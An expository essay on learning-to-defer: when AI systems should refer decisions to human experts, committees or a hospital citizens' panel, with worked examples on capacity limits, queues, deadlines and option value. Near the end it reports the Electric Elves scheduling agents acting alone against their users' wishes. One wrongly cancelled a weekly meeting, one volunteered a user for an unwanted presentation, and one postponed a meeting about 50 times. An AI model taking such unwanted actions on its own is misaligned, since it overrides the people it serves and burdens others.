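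The results with the 170 real workers were weaker. The system was right 85 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for its classifier alone, but a simple majority of everyone who had labelled the tweet did at least as well. Committees did worse than the classifier unless they had about 60 members or more. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to having few past answers from each worker, which made it hard to tell good workers from bad ones.

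The best size for a committee depends on the fee. Suppose clinicians are each right 80 percent of the time, make independent mistakes and decide by majority:

| Clinicians asked | Chance the majority is right | Minus fees of 0.02 each | Minus fees of 0.06 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.740 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.836 | 0.716 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.842 | 0.642 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.827 | 0.547 |

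At the lower fee the hospital should ask five clinicians, and at the higher fee only one.

In *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) rank the model and all the experts by how cost-effective they are on a case, and send the case to the top k. With k = 1, this is the usual rule. One trained policy works for every k, so the hospital could ask more people without retraining. In another version, the system learns to choose how many experts to ask about each case, based on the case's difficulty and the experts' quality and fees. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) tested this version on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. It was more accurate and cost less than asking one expert or a fixed number of them.

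Choosing the best individuals doesn't always produce the best committee. If a hospital is choosing three of six clinicians, the three with the best individual records might each be right 85 percent of the time. But if they trained together and always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also right only 85 percent of the time. If the other three are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time.

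### Experts the system has not met

Clinicians change shifts, and a system trained on one clinician's record may misjudge how accurate the next one is. Training it on the average clinician may not help. Suppose half the clinicians judge 95 percent of worn hips correctly and the other half judge 55 percent correctly. The average is 75 percent, so a system that judges 80 percent of them correctly would never refer a worn hip, even when one of the better clinicians was on duty.

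Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, give the rejector a small sample of past cases, with the current expert's answers and the correct ones. A neural network turns each example into a list of numbers and averages the lists into a description of the expert, which the rejector uses along with the new case. In a refined version, examples that resemble the new case count for more, so a clinician who is poor overall but good with hips can still be given hip cases. Because the network is trained on samples from many experts, it can assess a new one without retraining. A doctor new to the hospital could supply the sample by diagnosing some old cases before her first shift.

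The researchers tested the system on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and images of skin lesions, giving it 50 past answers from each expert (140 for the lesions). They simulated ten experts for training and replaced five of them for the test. When the experts had different specialities, the system was more accurate than one that modelled the average expert, and the experts did better on the cases it deferred. The advantage shrank as the experts became more alike. When the system had no past answers from an expert, it decided nearly 99 percent of cases itself, which is a sensible default.

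All of these experts were simulated. Each knew one category perfectly, or five for the traffic signs, and was equally unreliable on all the others. A real clinician's strengths are probably less clear-cut, so Tailor and colleagues' method might need more than 50 answers to find them.

*Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* (2026) reports that methods of this kind can fail when a new expert is unlike those in the training data, because they tie what they learn about experts to particular categories. If all the training experts were good at melanoma, for example, the system may make poor use of an expert who is good at a different skin disease. The paper's alternative treats the categories as interchangeable. An earlier version, *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025), reported a relative improvement of up to 28 percent with unseen experts on four sets of medical images.

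Experts can also come and go, or become less accurate when they are tired. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, after each case the system gets feedback only on whether whoever decided it was right, so it sometimes chooses at random to keep learning about the others. Under the paper's assumptions, the system's total extra loss compared with the best fixed rule grows no faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of cases. With 1,000 times as many cases, the limit on the average extra loss per case falls to a tenth.

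Collecting the training data can be expensive too, because standard methods need every expert's answer to every case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that asks at most one expert per case. It keeps a set of candidate rules for choosing experts and picks one expert at random for each case. It is more likely to ask the expert it picked if the rules differ on whether to choose that expert, and it drops rules that perform far worse than the best one. It matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40 percent of the queries.

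### Disagreements about values

All these methods compare experts' answers with a known right answer. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* points out that we can assess an expert's reliability only against a consistent source of truth. The citizens' panel has no such source for its priority rule.

Suppose 60 of 100 panel members would put severe pain ahead of a long wait, and 40 would do the opposite. The 60 percent is only the share of members who hold that view, so the deferral rule should not use 0.6 as the panel's chance of being right. In Condorcet's calculation, each member gives the right answer 60 percent of the time, and a bigger group's majority is more likely to be right. If members differ in their values, a bigger panel only measures the split more precisely, and ten thousand members might still divide 60 to 40.

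A clinician outvoted on a diagnosis still wants the patient to get the right treatment, so she has reason to be glad if her colleagues turn out to be right. But panel members who care most about long waits lose something they value whenever the panel puts pain first, however well informed the majority is.

Most real disagreements probably have more than one cause. The hospital could give members the facts they lack and see whether they then agree, or ask them again a month later. Members who change their answers for no reason were probably unsure. Any disagreement that remains could still be about the facts, though, because people can read the same evidence differently.

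Using the experts' majority answer when the right answer is missing can preserve a bias, as Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022) show in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*. Suppose 80 percent of experts are always right about group A and only guess about group B, while the other 20 percent do the reverse. An expert picked at random is right about 90 percent of cases from A and 60 percent from B. Keswani and colleagues prove that this gap does not shrink if the system trains on its own experts' answers. Their remedy is to start with experts whose background suits the case, which means deciding in advance whose judgement should count.

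*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) has the operator make that decision openly. Its main example is detecting toxic online comments, where groups often disagree about what is toxic. The operator specifies a jury, such as twelve people, half of them women. A model trained on individual annotators' past labels predicts how each would judge a new comment. The system draws annotators who fit the specification, combines their predicted judgements, and repeats the draw to find a typical result. In a field evaluation, practitioners chose diverse juries, which changed 14 percent of the classifications.

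A serious objection is that choosing the jury is a political act that can decide the outcome. Suppose 70 percent of patients with chronic pain would put pain first, but only 40 percent of other residents would. A jury of twelve with two pain patients would cast 5.4 votes for "pain first" on average, so the rule would usually fail to get a majority. With six pain patients, the average would be 6.6 votes, and the rule would pass slightly more often than not.

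Gordon and colleagues point out that ordinary majority labelling also makes this choice, but implicitly, and overrides minorities in the process. That seems right, and people can at least challenge a choice they can see. But it doesn't explain why the operator should make it. Mini-publics select their members by lottery instead, although someone still has to decide which population to draw from.

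### Why a collective body is not a pool of experts

In learning to defer, a committee is a set of separate answers that the designer combines with a formula. A collective body has its own procedure for combining its members' views, and those views may change before the vote. In discussion, members can learn facts that only one of them knew, or think of a rule that none of them had considered. They can also persuade each other of something false, in which case their mistakes are no longer independent.

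The voting rule can affect the decision even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose nine panel members rank three options: pain first, longest wait first, and a points system that counts both.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Pain | Points | Wait |
| 3 | Wait | Points | Pain |
| 2 | Points | Wait | Pain |

The same opinions can produce any of the three verdicts, depending on how the panel votes. If everyone votes once and the most popular option wins, that is "pain first", with four votes. If the panel drops the least popular option and votes again, "longest wait first" wins by five to four. If it compares the options two at a time, the points system wins, beating "pain first" by five to four and "longest wait first" by six to three.

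A body can even reach a verdict that every member opposes. Suppose the members agree that the hospital should adopt the points system only if it is fair to older patients, affordable, and based on pain scores that clinicians can assign consistently. A third of the members doubt that it is fair, another third doubt that it is affordable, and the rest doubt the pain scores, so everyone opposes the system. On each condition, though, two-thirds of the members think the system passes, so if the panel votes on the conditions separately and follows the results, it will adopt the system. Philosophers call this conflict the discursive dilemma.

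A system could predict every member's opinion correctly and still get the panel's verdict wrong, because the verdict also depends on the panel's procedure and on how discussion changes members' minds.

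## How should scarce human attention be rationed?

The usual deferral rule refers a patient whenever the clinician's chance of being right, minus the fee for asking, is higher than the system's. Because the rule is applied to each patient separately, in a busy week it could refer sixty patients to clinicians who have time for thirty. In 2022 Leitão and colleagues listed capacity among the practical problems that research on learning to defer had not addressed. Researchers have since developed good methods for teams that decide many cases a day, but these only partly apply to a body that hears a few questions a year.

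### The price of a slot

If the clinicians have room for B cases, the hospital should work out the net gain from referring each patient and refer the B patients with the largest gains. It should leave a slot empty if the gain would be negative. Here are six patients, with a fee of 0.02 for each consultation:

| Patient | System's chance of being right | Clinician's chance of being right | Net gain from referring |
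|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Heart valve | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Worn hip | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Gallstones | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Cataract | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Rare disease | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.12 |

With unlimited time, the clinicians should see the first five. With three slots, they should see the first three, for a total gain of 0.66.

Referring the last patient admitted, the one with the worn hip, gains 0.10, so another patient should take that slot only if referring them would gain more. A fourth slot would be worth 0.08, so the hospital shouldn't pay more than that for overtime. If patients arrive one at a time, the hospital can estimate the threshold for a slot from earlier weeks and add it to the fee.

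When some consultations take longer than others, the hospital should compare gains per minute. If the clinician could see three patients with worn hips in the time it takes to examine the heart valve patient, seeing those three would gain 0.30 in total, while seeing the valve patient would gain only 0.23.

### Dividing cases among several experts

Sending each patient to the best available expert can waste that expert's time. Suppose a cardiologist and a general practitioner each have one slot left. The cardiologist would be right about the first patient 95 percent of the time and the general practitioner 90 percent. For the second patient, the figures are 94 and 60 percent. The expected number of right answers is 1.55 if the cardiologist sees the first patient and the general practitioner sees the second, but 1.84 if they swap.

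*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes DeCCaF, a system that considers a whole batch of cases together, such as a day's work. One model estimates how likely the classifier is to be right about each case, and another estimates how likely each expert is to be right. Because the second model covers the whole team, it can learn from records in which only one expert saw each case. A constraint solver then finds the best way to assign each case to exactly one decision-maker without exceeding anyone's capacity. The hospital enters the capacities on the day, so it doesn't have to retrain the models when a clinician is on holiday.

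Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on fraud detection, using a public dataset of a million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1 percent of them fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, which nine simulated analysts and a classifier then divided roughly equally. Each analyst's chance of making a mistake depended on the details of the application, which made the analysts more realistic than the simulated experts in most earlier tests.

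These are the costs per 100 flagged applications in the main setting, where missing a fraud costs 1 and rejecting an honest applicant costs 0.057:

| Method | Stricter alert model | Looser alert model |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every flagged application | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier decides them all | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| One-versus-all, best available expert | 3.63 | 3.55 |
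| DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

Alves and colleagues report an average saving of 8.4 percent across six settings, roughly the gap between DeCCaF and the one-versus-all method. DeCCaF was significantly better than that method in five of the six. In the sixth, where false alarms carried the smallest penalty and the alert model was stricter, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment.

It's hard to tell where the saving comes from, because DeCCaF both models the analysts together and assigns the whole batch at once, while its rival does neither. The test also gave the classifier only about a tenth of the cases, although a classifier can handle almost any number. The results are therefore better evidence about which person should get a case than about whether a person should get it at all. *FiFAR* (2023) is a larger test of the same kind, with 50 simulated analysts and 300 scenarios.

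The way of assigning patients that works best for the hospital may be unfair to its staff. If the system sends the hardest patients to the best clinician, her measured accuracy will fall, and she may look worse than a colleague with easier ones. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every expert some randomly chosen cases and judging them on those. Their answers on these cases would also be useful for retraining the system.

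DeCCaF relies on estimates of who is reliable, and these can go out of date when fraudsters change their methods. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should then switch to a different deferral policy. Their two methods choose the policy by estimating how much of the models' uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. They report that both methods beat earlier ones at fraud detection, and both stay within capacity limits.

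### When the queue grows

A hospital often can't wait for a full batch of patients before deciding whom to refer. If patients arrive one at a time, each referral lengthens the queue for a clinician. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using a language model that answers questions and can send some of them to an expert who is always right. There is a penalty for each wrong answer, each review, and each round that a question waits in the queue.

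Suppose a consultation takes an hour and costs 0.05, each hour a patient spends waiting or in consultation costs 0.03, and a wrong decision costs 1. If nobody is waiting, a referral costs 0.08, so the system should refer a patient when it is less than 92 percent sure. If nine patients are ahead, the new one will take ten hours and the referral costs 0.35, so the system should refer only when it is less than 65 percent sure. Both thresholds are slightly too high, because the new patient may also delay patients who arrive later. Saketos and colleagues include that delay and prove that the optimal threshold falls as the backlog grows.

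Methods that ignore the queue of questions awaiting human review can perform much worse than those that account for it. In one test, the expert finished a review in only 20 percent of rounds, and methods that ignored the queue kept it full about half the time. Their excess loss was more than 200 times that of the best queue-aware method. When the expert finished every review before the next question arrived, accounting for the queue made no difference.

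The system also has to learn how reliable its confidence is, but it learns whether an answer was right only if it refers the question to a human, a limitation called selective feedback. The feedback is delayed because referred questions wait in a queue.

With selective feedback, an estimate that is too optimistic may never be corrected. Suppose the hospital's system is right about 60 percent of patients with a certain pattern of symptoms, but happens to be right about the first five it refers, which has about an 8 percent chance of happening. The system now estimates that it is always right about such patients, so it stops referring them and gets no more evidence. If it had done unusually badly on the first five instead, it would have kept referring these patients, and the additional feedback would have raised its estimate.

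Saketos and colleagues therefore make their method, KL-PBD, pessimistic. For each level of confidence, it estimates accuracy as the lowest value reasonably consistent with the reviews so far, and this estimate starts at zero. It then applies the threshold that would be best for the current queue if the estimate were true. As reviews come in, the estimate rises and the system refers fewer questions.

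They measure regret, the total extra cost compared with a policy that knows each confidence level's accuracy from the start. If every level is clearly above or below the threshold, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. In the worst case it grows roughly with the square root of that number, so 100 times as many questions would produce about 10 times the regret, and the average per question would fall to a tenth. They also prove that no method can do much better in general.

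In a test with 100,000 medical questions and a small Qwen model, KL-PBD's regret was about 100, equivalent to 100 wrong answers. A version that used the average accuracy so far, with no pessimistic adjustment, had a regret of about 2,240. On one set of mathematics problems, that version's regret varied by chance from 11 to 10,658 between runs, and the runs that referred fewer questions did worse.

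Learning was less useful when the model's confidence was already accurate. On the same mathematics problems, a method that used the model's confidence as given had a regret of 102, compared with about 299 for KL-PBD. The tests also assume that the expert never makes a mistake and that hard questions take no longer to review than easy ones, which seems unlikely in a hospital.

### Several agents and one person

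A person who supervises several AI agents may get questions from all of them at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models this situation with a person who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question in each period. Instead of asking, an agent can search existing records for the missing information or work on parts of the task that don't depend on it. It can also keep searching after it has asked, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

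Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 60 percent chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds an existing answer half the time, the first search has a 30 percent chance of succeeding. After one failure the chance falls to 21 percent, and after two, to 14 percent. An agent with nothing else to do should search until the chance is low enough, then ask a human.

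An agent with other work may do better to ask sooner, because it can carry on while it waits. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the probability that the person has to answer rises from 50 to 75 percent when one unit of such work is added, yet asking sooner is still the optimal policy. Asking more often may therefore be a better use of the person's time.

It would be convenient to give each waiting question a score and answer the highest first. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based only on the question's own task can always be optimal. Their example has three tasks:

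- Task A costs 4 for every period of delay, and a search has a 75 percent chance of finding the answer.
- Task B costs 1 a period, and a search has a 10 percent chance.
- Task C costs 0.5 a period, and only the person can answer it.

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected cost of 6.10 compared with 6.14 for answering B first. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B first, even though nothing about A or B has changed, for an expected cost of 7.36 compared with 7.65. While the person answers B, A's agent will probably find its own answer, and the person can then move on to C.

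The exact calculation becomes impractical with many tasks, so Wang and colleagues use an approximation. For each pair of tasks, they calculate the total penalty when the tasks share one person and when each has its own. The difference is the sharing penalty for that pair. Suppose two tasks can't proceed without an answer and the person is available half the time. The less urgent task then waits two extra periods on average, so if each period adds a penalty of 1, the sharing penalty is 2. The Pairwise Coordination Policy adds up the sharing penalties for every pair and picks the plan with the lowest estimated total penalty.

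On 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, the policy's cost averaged 0.07 percent above the optimum and was 1.87 percent above it in the worst case. The policy cost 18 percent less than always asking about the most urgent task, 29 percent less than searching once and then asking, and 31 percent less than asking in random order.

Most of this saving comes from weighing searching against asking for each task separately. A policy that did this but ignored the tasks' competition for the person's attention cost only about 1 percent more than the pairwise policy. The difference grew to 12 percent with 48 tasks. In a small trial with language-model agents doing procurement tasks, it was 11 percent when the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, but that figure comes from ten sets of tasks with widely varying results.

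The model assumes that every answer is right and that the designer knows how often searches succeed and how often the person is available. When the estimate of availability was 20 percentage points too low, the policy's gap to the optimum averaged only 0.74 percent but reached 10 percent in the worst case.

### Bodies that hear a few questions a year

Meta's Oversight Board has to ration its attention much more severely than any of these experts. According to its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025), the Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than the year before. It issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. Thirty-two of the decisions were standard, 31 were summary, and 2 were expedited decisions about the violence after Venezuela's election. The Board's bylaws allow about 90 days for a standard decision and 30 days for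 an expedited one.

The Board recommends changes to Meta's rules as well as correcting individual posts, and Meta must respond publicly to these recommendations within 60 days. Without them, the Board's 65 decisions would make almost no difference to half a million appeals. One of its opinions concerned Meta's practice of removing posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", about people it classed as dangerous. This led to more removals than any other single word. After Meta changed the rule, the Board found that the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5 percent, though other events could have contributed. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

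The US Supreme Court is also highly selective, hearing argument in about 60 cases a year out of roughly 4,000 petitions. Four of the nine justices must vote to take a case. Under the court's rules, it rarely takes one just because a lower court misapplied a correctly stated rule. It is more likely to take a case when lower courts disagree about what the law means. A hospital could look for similar signs that its priority rule is unclear, such as two of its sites ranking the same kind of patient differently.

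For a body like this, the value of a slot depends mainly on how many other decisions the answer will settle. Suppose the citizens' panel can hear two questions a year, and the hospital's managers make these estimates:

| Question | Patients affected | Chance the panel rejects the current rule | Harm per patient if it does | Most the answer could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does severe pain come before a long wait? | 20,000 | 20% | $100 | $400,000 |
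| Do patients who miss an appointment keep their place? | 6,000 | 30% | $100 | $180,000 |
| Do people who care for a relative get priority? | 1,500 | 40% | $200 | $120,000 |
| Do patients with learning disabilities get longer operating slots? | 200 | 50% | $500 | $50,000 |

The panel should hear the first two questions, and the price of a slot is $180,000. The second question wouldn't justify a $300,000 panel by itself, but it can be added to one the hospital is convening anyway.

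These values assume the questions are independent. If the panel's answer on pain would also suggest what to do about carers, the hospital gains less by asking about both. It should therefore compare whole sets of questions, as with agents sharing one person. Staff can also check whether an earlier verdict already answers a question. The system can keep ordering the patients whom the question doesn't affect.

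The hospital may also want to keep a slot free for emergencies. Suppose one slot is left, an ordinary question is worth $100,000, and there is a 30 percent chance that an urgent question worth $500,000 will come up later in the year. Keeping the slot free is worth $150,000 on average, which is more than the $100,000 from using it now, so the hospital should keep it free even if the ordinary question can't wait.

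Learning from experience is much harder at this scale. In one of Saketos and colleagues' tests, KL-PBD had received 2,649 expert reviews after 50,000 questions, and its estimates were still imprecise. A panel that hears two questions a year would take over 1,300 years to provide as many reviews. The hospital therefore can't rely on past verdicts to learn which questions are worth asking, and someone has to make that judgment.

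A second body could take the individual cases, as the clinicians do at the hospital. Appeals Centre Europe is an out-of-court service for people in the EU who want to challenge decisions by Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok or YouTube. It received nearly 10,000 disputes in its first ten months, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025).

### Who chooses the questions

The formulas take as given the list of cases, the capacity and how bad each mistake would be. For a public body, people with an interest in the outcome may control all three. Whoever controls them has agenda power, which is the power to choose which questions the body decides.

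The hospital's managers wrote the current priority rule, and they also estimate the chance that the panel will reject it. If they put that chance at 2 percent instead of 20, the question about pain is worth only $40,000 and drops to the bottom of the list. The panel never hears it, so the managers never find out that they were wrong. This is the same selective feedback problem as before, except that the managers may prefer not to know. The estimate of harm per patient is also partly a value judgement, much like the one the hospital wants from the panel.

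The Oversight Board has some protection against this, because users can appeal to it directly and it selects its own cases. In 2024 it chose some of them because of its interest in elections. Meta can also refer cases, and referred eight that year. Meta also pays for the Board's capacity, and in 2024 it confirmed another $30 million to fund the Board through 2027, while the Board made targeted budget cuts. The money goes into an irrevocable trust, so Meta can't take it back after a decision it dislikes, but the Board will need more after 2027.

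A valuable slot also attracts lobbying. If a company would earn $500,000 more from one version of the priority rule, it could spend much of that on getting the question onto the panel's list. The queueing model assumes that cases arrive independently of what the system does, but if the hospital chose questions by the number of complaints, organised groups would send more. The 558,235 appeals to the Oversight Board likewise come only from people who knew they could appeal and thought it worth the effort.

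Even if the estimates are honest and the hospital follows its formula correctly every year, some groups may never get a slot. The question about learning disabilities involves the greatest harm per patient on the list, but it concerns only 200 patients and is worth at most $50,000. New questions about common conditions will keep arriving, and each year some of them will probably be worth more.

The hospital could reserve one of the two slots for small groups. If the reserved slot went to the patients with learning disabilities this year, the hospital would give up an answer it estimates to be worth $180,000 for one worth $50,000. The managers would have to defend that $130,000 cost publicly.

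It could instead fill one slot every few years by lottery from all the questions anyone has proposed. This would give small groups a chance and make lobbying for that slot less worthwhile, although a group could still submit the same question many times. The lottery would also sometimes test the managers' confidence by sending the panel a rule they were sure about, which they would never choose to send themselves.

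## What does waiting for an answer cost?

The hospital may wait nine months for a verdict after a citizens' panel takes up a question. Patients may come to harm in the meantime. The answer may also arrive after the hospital has had to decide without it, or arrive in time but rest on facts that have since changed. The models by Saketos and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues include only the harm during the wait, and in both, delay does not make an answer less correct.

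### A rule with a deadline

Suppose an answer is worthless after some deadline. The system should then ask only if

q × V > c + w

where q is the chance that the answer arrives in time, V is its value if it does, c is the fee, and w is the expected cost of waiting. The system pays c and w even if the answer comes too late.

For patients like the man with the heart valve, an answer from the clinician who is right 95 percent of the time was worth 15, and the examination cost 6. Suppose a reply takes an hour on average and is equally likely to come at any moment. Each hour of waiting costs 0.5, because staff can't prepare the operating theatre. If tomorrow's operating list closes in three hours, there is a 95 percent chance of a reply in time. Asking is worth 14.3 on average and costs about 6.5, so the system should ask. If the list closes in half an hour, the chance is 39 percent. Asking is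 worth 5.9 and costs 6.2, so the system should decide alone.

If it came at once, the $300,000 panel's verdict on severe pain and long waits was worth at most $400,000 for 20,000 patients, or $20 each. Suppose those patients join the list over two years. In nine months, though, the hospital will already have applied the provisional rule to 7,500 of those patients. The verdict can help only the other 12,500, so it is worth at most $250,000, and the hospital shouldn't convene the panel for its answer alone. (The missing $150,000 could instead count as a cost of waiting, but it shouldn't count twice.)

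A slow body makes more sense for rules that will last a long time. If the hospital expects to keep the rule for four years, 32,500 patients could still benefit, and the limit rises to $650,000. Suppose the hospital must also commit to a rule within a year, when it signs a contract for new scheduling software, and the panel has a 20 percent chance of missing that date. The verdict would then be worth up to $520,000 on average, still well above the fee.

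### Answers that go out of date

The longer the hospital waits for an answer or keeps relying on it, the more likely the facts are to change. Suppose there is a one in three chance that, by the time the clinician's report arrives, the man's condition has changed so much that the report is no guide to it. His chance of needing to be moved up would then be 20 percent, the same as for any similar patient. The value of the answer falls from 15 to 5.4, which is less than the fee. If the chance of such a change is above about 52 percent, the answer is worth nothing, because the system should leave him where he is even if the clinician recommends moving him up.

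The facts the panel members heard may change faster than their views about pain and waiting. If the hospital opens a second operating theatre and nobody waits more than three months, it no longer needs to know how much pain should outweigh a year of waiting. The hospital could ask the panel for a rule with conditions, such as one weighting for when typical waits exceed six months and another for when they are shorter. This takes more of the panel's time, but the verdict is more likely to still apply if waiting times change. The hospital could also record which facts the members relied on, so that staff can tell when to ask again.

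### Taking the decision back

The system's options so far have been to decide alone or to ask and wait. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, add two more. The system can take the decision back if nobody replies, or it can give people more time to answer, for example by postponing a meeting. They call a planned sequence of such steps a transfer-of-control strategy. A hospital system might ask a clinician, wait two hours, hold the operating slot until the next day, ask again, and finally decide alone.

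To compare strategies, the designer needs to know how good each party's decision would be, how likely a reply is at each moment, how the cost of waiting grows, and what it costs to buy time. If the system asks a person and takes the decision back at time T, the expected value is

∫ p(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + (1 − F) [Q_A − W(T)]

with the integral running from 0 to T. Here p(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, and F is the chance of a reply by T. Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the system's decisions, and W(t) is the cost of waiting until t.

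Suppose the clinician's decision would be better than the system's by 15, there is a 50 percent chance of a reply in each hour, and successive hours of waiting cost 2, 4, 8 and 16. Each hour of waiting gains 7.5 on average, so the system should wait two hours and then decide, because the third hour costs 8. If every hour cost 2, it should wait for as long as the reply takes, because the average gain from another hour would always exceed the cost. Scerri and colleagues derive the general result that if waiting costs don't accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, a system that was right to ask should never take the decision back.

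Now suppose that after the first two hours the hospital can postpone closing the list, so that the next two hours again cost 2 and 4. One postponement is worth up to 7.25. It helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very high nor very low, because a person who hardly ever answers probably won't reply in the extra time either, and one who answers quickly won't need it.

### Scheduling agents with real users

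Scerri and colleagues developed this approach after their own agents failed. In the Electric Elves project at the University of Southern California, each member of a research group had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations. In the first version, Friday learned from the user's past answers when to ask. It then waited indefinitely for a reply, while other people sat in the meeting room not knowing whether the user was coming.

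The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. One agent ran out of time and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, because the rule it had learned didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

The new version planned its whole sequence of steps in advance and took the cost to other people into account. Each further postponement of a meeting cost more than the last, and the designers effectively ruled out a fourth. Users took about five minutes to reply at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when the question was whether to give a presentation. For a small meeting with the user in the office, Scerri and colleagues estimated these values:

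| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Ask and wait for as long as it takes | −277 |
| Decide alone | 14.8 |
| Ask, then take the decision back | 41.9 |
| Ask, buy time, then take the decision back | 42.05 |

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes on their own. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the earlier disasters and that its remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. However, the designers were among the users, and there was no comparison group. The trial supports comparing costs rather than using a fixed time limit, but it can't show how close the agents came to the best strategy, because the designers had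 no agreed way to tell what the best decision would have been.

Some people also adapted to the agents by coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. In *Electric Elves*, a retrospective on the project, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) draw lessons about privacy and social norms as well as adjustable autonomy.

The hospital could plan for a slow panel in much the same way. It could announce a date after which it will choose a rule itself, and allow one extension. If the hospital has promised to follow the panel's verdict, this date should be part of the panel's remit from the start, because taking the decision back would otherwise break that promise. A standing body can also keep a faster procedure for urgent cases, as Meta's Oversight Board does.

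### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have studied when it is better to delay an irreversible action. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much it will be worth to preserve. Since wilderness can't be restored after building, waiting keeps both options open. Henry made a similar argument in the same year. Dixit and Pindyck developed the idea for business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the environmental and business versions are formally equivalent.

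Suppose the hospital is thinking of closing a small surgical unit. It couldn't reopen the unit, because the surgeons would leave. There is a 60 percent chance that closing it would gain 100 and a 40 percent chance that it would lose 100. A report due next year will show which. Closing the unit now is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20

If the hospital waits, it will close the unit only if the report is favourable. Because the benefit comes a year later, the hospital multiplies it by 0.9:

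0.9 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0) = 54

Waiting is better by 34, even though closing the unit now looks worthwhile. Without the report, waiting a year would only reduce the 20 to 18. Fisher points out that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime.

Acting at once can be better than waiting, even when the act is irreversible. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $100 now, and from next year the price will be either $150 or $50 permanently, with equal probability. Building now is worth $300, while waiting and building only if the price rises is worth $386. But if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because it would lose more revenue by waiting than it could save by avoiding a bad investment. In other cases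 a long wait is justified. The economists McDonald and Siegel found in simulations that it can be best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

The advantage of waiting also shrinks if the hospital can undo a bad decision. Suppose it could reopen the surgical unit after an unfavourable report, so that a mistaken closure would cost less than 100 in total:

| Loss from a mistaken closure | Value of closing now | Value of waiting | Advantage of waiting |
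|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no reopening) | 20 | 54 | 34 |
| 50 | 40 | 54 | 14 |
| 15 | 54 | 54 | 0 |
| 5 | 58 | 54 | −4 |

If reopening is cheap enough, the hospital should close the unit now and reverse the decision if it turns out badly.

All this assumes that the report arrives whether or not the hospital acts. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning. If the hospital could learn the effects of the closure only by closing at least part of the unit, waiting would teach it nothing. It could instead close a tenth of the unit, worth 2 on average, and close the rest a year later if that went well, worth another 48.6. The total of 50.6 is far more than the 20 from closing everything at once. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, finds that some standard conclusions need to change when partial development is possible.

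### Who pays for the delay

The calculation for the surgical unit leaves out any harm to patients while the hospital waits. But closing the unit might free surgeons for patients at the main site who are getting worse. In that case, waiting is better only if a year's delay does less than 34 units of harm. The factor of 0.9 doesn't cover that harm, because it only slightly reduces a benefit that people still receive, and a patient who dies in the fourth month of the delay receives no benefit.

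Delay can therefore do irreversible harm too. The OECD notes that a society may be unable to recover the benefits it gives up or the money it spends on a policy, for example on equipment with only one use, such as fishing fleets. When both acting and waiting do permanent harm, irreversibility alone is no reason to wait, and the hospital has to compare the two harms.

People who prefer the current arrangement can also use this argument to block change. Suppose the report has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any given year. If waiting harms nobody, it is still worth 28, compared with 20 for closing the unit now. The hospital should act only if the chance falls below about 6 percent. An opponent of the closure who can hold up the report could therefore delay the decision for many years, and the calculation would favour waiting each year. Friday delayed a meeting in much the same way, by repeatedly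 postponing it by five minutes.

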